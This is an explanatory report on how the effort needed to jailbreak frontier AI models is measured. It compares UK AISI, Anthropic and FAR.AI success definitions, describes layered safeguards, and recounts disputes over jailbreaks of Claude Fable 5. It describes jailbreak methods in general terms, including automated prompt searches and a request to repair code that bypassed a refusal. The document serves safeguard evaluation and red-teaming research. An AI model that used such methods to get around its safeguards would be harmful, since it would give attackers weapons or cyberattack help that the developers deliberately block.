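# How much expert effort it takes to jailbreak successive frontier AI models

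## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the people who test them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop misuse. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) worry most about misuse that helps someone build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. They attack their own models before and after release to find weaknesses, and they allow outsiders to do the same. A group that does this work is called a red team. Red teams increasingly report their results as the effort needed to find a jailbreak, measured either in the working time skilled attackers took or in the money an attacker would have to spend. These figures are often the basis for claims that a new model is harder to break than an older one.

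### One harmful request, layer by layer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard designed for the developer Anthropic. A user's question goes first to an input classifier, a separate AI system that blocks exchanges it judges harmful. The developer writes the rules in ordinary language, for example that purifying restricted chemicals is harmful but explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. A language model without safety training then generates many example exchanges from those rules, and the classifier learns from the examples.

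A request that passes this check reaches the model, which has been trained to decline requests of this kind, a process called refusal training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a form of this training in which the model learns the text of the company's safety policy and how to reason about it before answering. When asked about the chemical, such a model finds the relevant part of the policy and drafts its reply accordingly.

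If the model starts to answer anyway, an output classifier checks the answer as it appears. Sharma and colleagues' classifier produces a new harm score after every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. In Anthropic's later design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the classifier reads the answer together with the question, because an answer can look innocent on its own. Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so the researchers put one that needs less compute in front of it. In one version, this first classifier screened all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to the larger one. In the final version, the first check is a simple statistical test on the model's internal signals.

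OpenAI uses much the same design. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged conversations go to a slower model, which compares the reply with a list of threats and can block it. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal signals. When it flags an answer, the system pauses that answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful.

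The remaining layers act later. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach a defined level of risk, sometimes with human reviewers, and can restrict, suspend or ban them. Its risk ratings also affect the earlier layers. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts rated as higher risk get a model that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, so an attacker's later attempts may face stricter limits than the first. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that goes further by checking customers' identities to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts, reporting the worst cases to the police, and retraining its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

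A jailbreak has to defeat both the refusal training and every classifier that can stop the exchange, all in the same conversation. After a researcher shared what looked like jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, the company said its classifiers are separate from the model, so they keep running even when a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological requests separately from its classifiers, because one trick would be more likely to fool both if they had learned from the same process.

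Account reviews and bans cannot take back an answer the user already has, but they can make the next one harder to get, which matters a great deal to someone who needs many attempts. They are awkward to test because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends its time replacing them instead of working on jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues proposed letting the red team keep its accounts while the developer tells its members each time a real user would have been banned and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get round the identity checks. Without a similar adjustment, the hours reported for a jailbreak reflect only the refusals and classifiers, and a real attacker might need longer.

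Each of these layers has drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues found that the version of their classifiers they considered fit for deployment required 23.7% more computing and raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues brought refusals down to 0.05%. The refusal rate matters because a developer can always make a model harder to jailbreak by having it refuse more requests. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had done this with Fable 5, setting the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless and let through only those that looked very clearly safe.

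Partly for this reason, developers often use classifiers for one category of misuse, such as biological weapons, and rely on refusal training alone for others. Everything above also assumes the developer runs the model on its own computers. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run it without the classifiers and cheaply train the refusals away, and nobody can ban the user.

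### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

People often post jailbreaks online, and many are a single screenshot of a model saying something it should not. Red teams that test for catastrophic misuse look instead for a universal jailbreak, which is one reusable method that works across most harmful requests in a category. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies compared it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic reply. Davies's team attacks frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested them since November 2023.

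The focus on universal jailbreaks reflects what a harmful project would require. Sharma and colleagues considered a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon with a model's help. This person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so the answers have to be reliable. The work has many steps, so the model has to help with the vast majority of the questions that come up. The person also needs instructions detailed enough to carry out, not just general knowledge. A stray reply does very little to meet these needs, whereas a universal jailbreak meets all of them and in effect turns the model into one without safeguards.

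OpenAI reasons similarly about biology and chemistry. It worries less about a single response that slips past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with their specific problems over many steps. The company calls this a hypothesis. It is plausible, but it is based on threat modelling rather than observation of attackers.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. The lowest category is minor jailbreaks, which only get the model to do things that its classifiers blocked out of caution. Next are narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour and do not carry over to others, and then universal ones. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended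 the model for all users for more than two weeks. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, and it classed the jailbreak as minor. Although Anthropic was judging its own product, the case shows that calling something a jailbreak does not establish how serious it is.

The case for focusing on universal jailbreaks is weaker in cybersecurity than in biology, because a single answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software could do serious damage. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published for cyber jailbreaks lets assessors raise a rating when one output is severe enough, even if the method behind it is narrow or unreliable. OpenAI gives priority to reusable attacks but also tracks narrower failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm. However, most published figures on jailbreaking effort are for universal jailbreaks,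 and the best-known ones concern biological or chemical misuse.

### Three ways of measuring effort

The most direct way to measure expert effort is to give a model to skilled attackers and record how much working time they spend before they have a jailbreak that meets the test's definition of success. UK AISI is the main public source of such figures. It tests models before and after release, as the government explained in the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and passes its findings to developers so that they can fix the problems. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tests safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tried the old and new safeguards of Fable 5 and found them extremely strong, but it gave no figure there for the hours they spent. Developers also hire private red teams;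 OpenAI used four for Astra.

A bounty program opens jailbreak testing to many more people and pays those who succeed. For Anthropic's first program, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later raised the top reward to $25,000 in a program for an unreleased system (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI opened its own program to invited and approved researchers with GPT-5.5, as the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5*. Bounty programs usually report the total time spent by all participants: more than 3,000 hours in Anthropic's first program and more than 1,700 in the tests that Cunningham and colleagues ran. These totals combine the hours of experienced attackers with those of people who tried only briefly, and they are partly estimates by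 the organisers.

The newest method leaves most of the search for jailbreaks to software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes one such system. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, wrote a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four frontier models. They used the results to estimate each model's cost to jailbreak, which is the amount of money an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The estimate for the strongest model was more than a hundred times the estimate for the weakest.

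Developers also run automated searches, but they tend to report them in computing time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip, converted here to the equivalent on an older Nvidia model) to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. This figure measures how hard the company looked, not how long an attacker would need, because the search continues after it finds a jailbreak and OpenAI's automated attackers may be much better or much worse than a determined person.

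These units can't be converted into one another. An hour of a UK AISI specialist's work counts for more than an average hour in a bounty, and neither has an equivalent in FAR.AI's dollar figures. A claim that one model is harder to jailbreak than another is well supported only when the same kind of testers attacked both in the same way.

### Why effort replaced a yes or no

For years, reporting whether anyone had broken a model's safeguards told people almost nothing, because someone always had. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, recorded universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model based on deep learning. OpenAI says it aims to make discovering one take considerable time and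 effort.

Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes reveals differences between models that are lost when the only question is whether a model can be jailbroken. Effort also affects whether a would-be attacker gives up, since safeguards that take only a few minutes to get past deter nobody. Clymer and colleagues compare the time needed to get past the safeguards with the time the model's help would save. If getting past them takes longer, the attacker gains nothing by using the model, even though someone has shown that it can be jailbroken.

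Davies's team also had a more practical reason to measure the time spent on jailbreaks. Davies complained that outsiders could hardly tell how secure models were, because they looked trivial to break on Twitter but very hard to break in some company papers. Both impressions can be accurate, since they may concern different subjects, models and ideas of success. Time gave the team one scale for all of them, though Davies called it "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

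The effort needed to jailbreak some models has risen steeply. UK AISI took about ten minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same to another that came out six months later. But it had still broken every system it tested up to late 2025, and some recent models fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Much of the argument about newer models is about how to reconcile these two findings. A few tests in 2026, including FAR.AI's, ended without a universal jailbreak against the strongest models.

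Davies said that in two years of this work, each advance by the defenders had led the team to build more sophisticated attacks. The time a jailbreak takes therefore depends on the attackers' skill as well as the strength of the safeguards, and a model that took seven hours to jailbreak in 2025 might take the same team less time today.

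## Deciding what counts as a broken model

The number of hours also depends on what the testers count as finishing. A red team could stop as soon as the model answers one forbidden question, or continue until a single method gets full and correct answers to a whole list of them. The list takes more work, even with the same people and the same model, so a figure like "seven hours" cannot be interpreted unless the testers also report what they had achieved by then.

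UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI all look for universal jailbreaks, but they differ on how many requests a jailbreak has to work on and how good the answers have to be.

### Three definitions of success

The UK AI Security Institute counts a model as broken when a method works across a range of harmful requests and yields information about as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. In describing its tests, the institute didn't specify a minimum number of requests or how close the accuracy has to be. It applied the accuracy test when it compared different developers' models and different kinds of misuse. For its best-known comparison, between the model that took ten minutes to jailbreak and the one that took more than seven hours, it instead measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The institute warned that compliance may not indicate risk, because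 a compliant answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

Anthropic's bounty tests use more precise thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants for one method that gets detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model writes a rubric listing the criteria for a detailed harmful answer, and further runs of a model check how many criteria the answer meets. An answer counts if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The main result is whether any method succeeded on all eight questions. The researchers also count what they call high-risk vulnerabilities, methods that work on more than five questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a method that works on most of the questions.

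*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test, which has a longer list of requests and a lower pass mark. The test has 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers are dangerous in themselves, and half openly state a harmful aim. A method counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each method on 8 requests per domain and then on 24, and dropped it wherever it worked on fewer than half.

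FAR.AI's automated graders give each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The answer needs 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance to what the attacker wanted, and 0.5 for the share of listed harmful details it contains. FAR.AI compiled those lists from the answers of a jailbroken Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it holds every model it tests to the same standard. Anthropic's standard depends on what the unguarded model can do.

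| | UK AISI | Anthropic's bounty tests | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | A range of harmful requests | 8 | 72 in each domain |
| What each answer needs | Accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards | At least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards | Passing scores for compliance and relevance, and at least half of the listed harmful details |
| How many requests the method must unlock | No published number | All 8 | More than 75% in one domain |

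### One attack under all three definitions

Suppose a red team finds a method after five hours of work and tries it on eight questions about biological weapons. Each question has a rubric of 20 details. The invented figures below show how many of these details the model's answers contain, with no safeguards and under attack, and what share of each answer is correct.

| Question | Details, no safeguards | Details, under attack | Correct, no safeguards | Correct, under attack |
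|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 18 | 13 | 85% | 45% |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 75% | 40% |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 85% | 55% |
| 6 | 16 | 12 | 80% | 45% |
| 7 | 14 | 10 | 75% | 35% |
| 8 | 16 | 3 | 80% | 40% |

The unguarded model's answer to question 1 contains 16 details, so under Anthropic's protocol the jailbroken model's answer needs at least half as many, or 8. It contains 14. The method also passes on questions 2 through 7, but on question 8 its answer contains 3 details and needs 8. The method is therefore not a universal jailbreak, although it still counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

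FAR.AI would require 10 of the 20 details in each answer. The same seven answers pass, assuming they also score well enough on compliance and relevance. If each question stands for nine similar ones in FAR.AI's longer list, the method works on 63 of 72 requests, or 87.5%, and FAR.AI would call the method universal.

UK AISI's accuracy test gives a different reason to reject the method. The answers are 45% correct on average, far below the 80% for the model without safeguards.

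Suppose the team works for another 20 hours and gets a good answer to question 8, but never improves the accuracy. Breaking the model took them 5 hours by FAR.AI's definition and 25 by Anthropic's, and by UK AISI's they have not broken it yet.

FAR.AI's definition is sometimes harder to meet than Anthropic's. A method that produced 9 details on every question would fully satisfy Anthropic's protocol, because no unguarded answer in the table has more than 18, but it would fail FAR.AI's test on every request.

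The choice of threshold also changes real results. Against an older version of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 methods that worked on more than five of the eight questions, but only four that worked on all eight. For a later version the counts were five and zero, and for the final version one and zero. Someone could accurately report the second result as "five high-risk vulnerabilities" or as "no universal jailbreak", and readers would get very different impressions of how strong the system was.

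Accuracy matters because bypassing the safeguards can make a model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while using two attacks of a kind that had beaten the older classifiers. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. FAR.AI does not check whether answers are correct. Timm and colleagues defend this partly by citing newer research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable. If that holds, the difference between a detailed answer and a correct one will matter less for the newest models than it did for Opus 4.

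Grading errors also shift the threshold. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and compared their labels with the automated grades. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks, but they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If those misses fell evenly across requests, a method that worked on all 72 biology requests would get credit for about 48, short of the 54 needed to reach 75%. In practice the misses probably cluster on borderline answers, and FAR.AI recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for one model, Grok 4.3. Still, the test is more likely to miss a universal jailbreak than to record a false one. Timm and colleagues found similar error rates across the models they could break, so the errors are unlikely to change the ranking.

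### What a jailbreak gives the attacker

Testers fill these lists with plainly harmful requests, so any method that passes has unlocked something the developer wants to block. This is less certain outside a test, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers do much of the same work.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Prohibited uses include ransomware, other malware, and sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk requests are for work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it or writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic wants the classifiers to block these requests too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk work includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign work includes debugging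 code and repairing simple or known flaws.

Anthropic's classifiers block some low-risk and benign requests out of caution, and Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. The jailbreaks it classes as minor unblock only requests in this margin, so the attacker obtains something Anthropic would have preferred to allow if it could have done so safely. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones both unlock dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic usually rates the narrow ones as low to moderate in severity because the attacker can do little with them.

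The distinction is useful, but the developer decides where the margin begins and ends. A wide margin gives people more harmless things to unlock, so a cautious developer may collect more jailbreak reports than a careless one. Developers also move the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update after which the biology classifier blocks far fewer benign requests than at launch. Tricking the model into answering one of those requests in June would have counted as a jailbreak, but a few months later the model might answer the same request without being tricked.

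### A draft scale of severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score the jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

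- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out what works. If the score is zero, the assessment stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same method works. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
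- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the method to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

The total sets the minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for instance, the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

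Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, to show how strongly capability gain depends on the date. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when, the example assumes, no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain level is zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

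Expert effort, which most jailbreak tests report, affects ratings on this scale mainly through discoverability. A universal jailbreak can be serious because of what it unlocks even if a specialist team took months to find it, and one found in a minute can be worthless. The scale also differs from UK AISI's definition because it compares a jailbroken model with the other tools available to attackers, whereas UK AISI compares it with a similar model that has no safeguards. A method that completely unlocked an outdated model would therefore be a full success for UK AISI's testers but could be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, because attackers already have better tools.

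*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes different axes for the US government. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain or repeat it. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also throughout a long conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. UK AISI's work on Fable 5 shows why depth could matter. According to CNAS, the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer tasks. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count this one as universal.

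### The disputes over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaking new models, posted on X that the model was "liberated". The evidence was screenshots with information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny presented as Fable 5's internal instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. The company said he had coaxed the model past its refusals, but it had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to obtain dangerous material. It said the answers contained general information from public sources, and some had not come from Fable 5. Even when a user selects Fable 5, the system passes sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also publishes its models' internal instructions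 and does not treat their disclosure as a security problem.

Pliny and Anthropic each used "jailbreak" in a sense that suited them. Pliny meant that the model had answered requests it was supposed to refuse, and Anthropic meant that someone had obtained serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Screenshots cannot show that a method meets any of the three testers' definitions, because they don't show how often it failed or what a model without safeguards would have answered. Anthropic's reply is plausible, but it relies on records that outsiders could not check.

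The dispute over Amazon's research had much larger consequences. Amazon's researchers found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair the same code, which required finding the flaws. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding in a call with the White House. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

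Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. This is why the government was concerned. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, cites reports that Amazon had described a way to reach Mythos 5 through a jailbreak, and that the White House worried about China's access to the model. According to CNAS, the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner" and issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public something close to Mythos 5, but a narrow one would not, so the strength of the government's case depended on how much the method unlocked.

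Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak unlocked very little. The company had received only verbal evidence, and the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with a flaw this small, no developer could release a new model. In later tests by Anthropic, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one exploit that Fable 5 had produced.

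Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She has said that Anthropic did not pay her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and she argued that no developer could remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The weakness in this position, Kahn pointed out, is that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. But he also noted that the method did not unlock Mythos's distinctive ability to find several flaws and combine them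 into an attack on its own.

Amazon's method falls well short of a universal jailbreak by any of the three testers' definitions. FAR.AI's technical cyber requests, for instance, cover six subjects, including malware, stolen credentials and attacks that knock a service offline. A method that gets a model to repair code is very unlikely to work on 75% of those requests.

The method's severity is harder to settle. On Anthropic's draft scale it would be CJS-0 if one accepts the finding that weaker models can do the same, because a capability gain of zero ends the assessment. It would probably have scored high on discoverability, since it began with a request that any programmer might make. An official concerned mainly with how easily other people could repeat it had some reason for alarm. Anthropic also published the scale after the dispute, and the scale supports the company's side. Anthropic's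 list of cybersecurity uses is less favourable to the company. It classes repairing known flaws as benign, but it places writing exploits in the high-risk group that the company wants to block, and Fable 5 had written an exploit.

According to Anthropic, the only source on this point, CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards both before and after the dispute, even though CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. Their assessment is compatible with Amazon's finding. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding what Anthropic would call a universal jailbreak, while Amazon's researchers got past one of its refusals with an everyday request. Someone who measured only the time to a first forbidden answer would have rated the model very weak.

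The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, even though Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. She was right that a fix would have a downside, since the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead.

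## Timing government expert teams

Most public figures for the time a jailbreak takes come from the red team that Xander Davies leads at UK AISI. Developers give the team advantages that ordinary attackers lack, because they want it to find weaknesses first. These advantages shorten the work, so the reported hours mean little unless the reader also knows the test conditions.

### Help from the developer

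In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and the August release of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that the team could attack one part of the system at a time, and it disabled account bans.

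When a request fails, an ordinary user sees a refusal or a blocked answer and has to guess which layer was responsible. UK AISI's testers could tell by reading the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that this access let them find some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find.

Anthropic gave both UK AISI and CAISI similar help with its classifiers, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers worked with several early versions of the classifiers, and with models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They had documents on how the safeguards worked and on vulnerabilities Anthropic already knew about. They also saw the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell whether one failed attempt had come closer than another. Testers also need the unprotected models to judge how much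 of a harmful answer a jailbreak has recovered.

Developers often supply the forbidden requests as well. OpenAI provided the cybersecurity requests for the 2026 test of GPT-5.5, and its policies defined biological misuse in the 2025 tests. Anthropic gave the government testers specific prohibited requests and the criteria for grading the answers. This approach suits a developer that wants to know whether its rules hold, but the test then covers only what that developer has decided to prohibit, and two developers may prohibit different things.

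UK AISI usually tests in rounds. It attacks a prototype, the developer strengthens it, and UK AISI attacks again. The team met OpenAI's staff about once a week in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the government testers during critical phases. By the later rounds, the testers know the system well. A quick jailbreak in the fourth round may therefore reflect what they learned in the first three, even if the safeguards have improved.

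The tests also differed from a real attack in that bans were switched off. Towards the end of the 2025 work, UK AISI could find universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's full system only with sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably notice a real attacker and eventually ban them. That is a reasonable inference from the flags, but the tests could not show how much bans would slow an attacker down.

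### What the team already knows

UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. For its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, it brought together specialists in attacking AI systems and biosecurity specialists, who can tell whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. A team like this starts each test with methods that worked before, and the reported hours don't include the years it took to accumulate them.

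The team also has its own software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile, describes the team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The model eventually gave a recipe. Anthropic reported that government testers built automated systems that gradually improve an attack, and used one to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026, UK AISI announced another automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

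Such tools make expert hours harder to interpret. If the software does most of the searching, a tester may need only a short time to set it up and read the results, while someone without it might need weeks to get as far.

### When the clock starts and stops

The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to defining its measure in a caption in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The measure is the time an expert red-teamer needs to find a universal attack that gets a high rate of compliance with requests the model was trained to refuse. The institute doesn't specify in the report's safeguards section how high that rate has to be.

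The institute also doesn't state there when timing starts, how many people took part in each test, how many requests they used, which models they tested, or what access they had to each. It doesn't explain whether the time includes studying the developer's documents, waiting for software to run, or checking a finished jailbreak on the full list. The institute wrote that it wanted to show broad trends, not to compare specific models or developers. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that, until that report, the institute had shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies.

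These omissions can make a large difference. Suppose two testers each spend an hour reading about a system and three hours attacking it. They then leave their software running for ten hours overnight, and it finds a jailbreak. In the morning one of them takes an hour to confirm that it works on the full list. Depending on the rule, this invented test could produce any of these figures:

| What the clock counts | Reported time |
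|---|---|
| The period in which the testers were attacking | 3 hours |
| The same work, added up across both testers | 6 hours |
| All human work, including reading and checking | 9 hours |
| Everything from the first document to the confirmed jailbreak | 15 hours |

UK AISI refers to "expert red teamer time" and "expert effort", which suggests it counts human work but not an overnight run. That would rule out the last line of the table, but the other three would still be possible.

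Luck also affects how long it takes to find a new jailbreak. A team that succeeds after seven hours might have succeeded after three or fifteen if it had tried its ideas in another order. Researchers normally deal with this kind of chance by repeating the experiment, but the same people cannot repeat it on the same model because they already know the answer. A developer could hire a second team of equal skill, but UK AISI reports a single time for each model in its comparisons, with no range.

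### Ten minutes and seven hours

In UK AISI's best-known comparison, the team found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes of an expert's time and the second more than 7 hours. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well, so a much higher standard for the second does not explain the extra time.

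Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. UK AISI rounds this to "~40x", which has since become the usual shorthand for progress in safeguards.

The ratio is less precise than it looks because the first jailbreak took so little time. If it had taken 15 minutes, the ratio would be 28, and if it had taken 7 minutes, the ratio would be 60. Davies said in his talk that it took "like 10 minutes", so either is possible. The ratio depends even more on what the timing includes. Adding an hour of preparation to both tests would change the times to 70 minutes and 8 hours, and the ratio would fall to about seven. The absolute times are safer to use than the ratio. An expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and about seven hours to jailbreak the second.

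The two times also cover different kinds of work. The jailbreak that beat the first system was already public and the team knew about it, so the 10 minutes cover finding and applying it but not the harder work of discovering it. No known method was enough for the second system, so the 7 hours include developing a new one. If that method had already been published, the team might have jailbroken the second system in minutes too.

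The comparison is still fair, because real attackers can use public jailbreaks too, and a system that falls to one offers very little resistance. The result is best understood as two findings. The developer of the second system had blocked the public methods the team would have tried first, and an expert team then needed about a day to invent another. The second finding holds only as long as the new method stays secret and the team's skills stay the same.

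Differences in the requests could also affect the comparison. UK AISI describes the requests as ones that the model "has been trained not to answer", so the two lists may have differed if the developers trained their models to refuse different things. The institute doesn't specify whether the lists differed.

The British government described the result slightly differently when it announced the report. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it wrote that the time had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations", which it called a roughly 40-fold improvement. UK AISI identifies the systems only as two leading ones, so they could have come from different companies with very different attitudes to safeguards. The company behind the first may have released a later model that was just as easy to break. The result therefore doesn't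 show that one company's new model was 40 times harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, though readers could easily take the government's wording that way.

UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one, but neither test measured how long a novice would take.

### Large differences at the same moment

Davies also compared two kinds of misuse on a single model, and these figures are just as important for judging a claim about a new model. His team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak the model for biological requests that the developer had specifically protected against, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

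That is a 30-fold difference within one model, nearly as large as the well-known difference between two. The comparison is also cleaner, because the same team attacked the same model, so the model's general quality can't explain the result. Davies attributed the difference to the developer's investment in blocking a small set of dangerous requests, and said this was one reason a model can look strong in company documents and weak on Twitter.

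UK AISI thinks categories with few legitimate uses may be easier to protect, since the developer can block them without hindering many ordinary users. Even in well-protected categories, the team found harmful requests that models answered without a jailbreak.

Jailbreak times also vary by company. For recent models from different providers, Davies put them at about 30 minutes for some and about 5 hours for others. Both figures are for biological misuse, according to UK AISI's report, so the type of misuse does not explain the tenfold difference. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which products it chooses to give the strongest ones.

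A buyer comparing two products can therefore learn more from the provider and the category than from the release date. A new model from a company that has invested little may be easier to jailbreak than a year-old model from one that has invested a lot.

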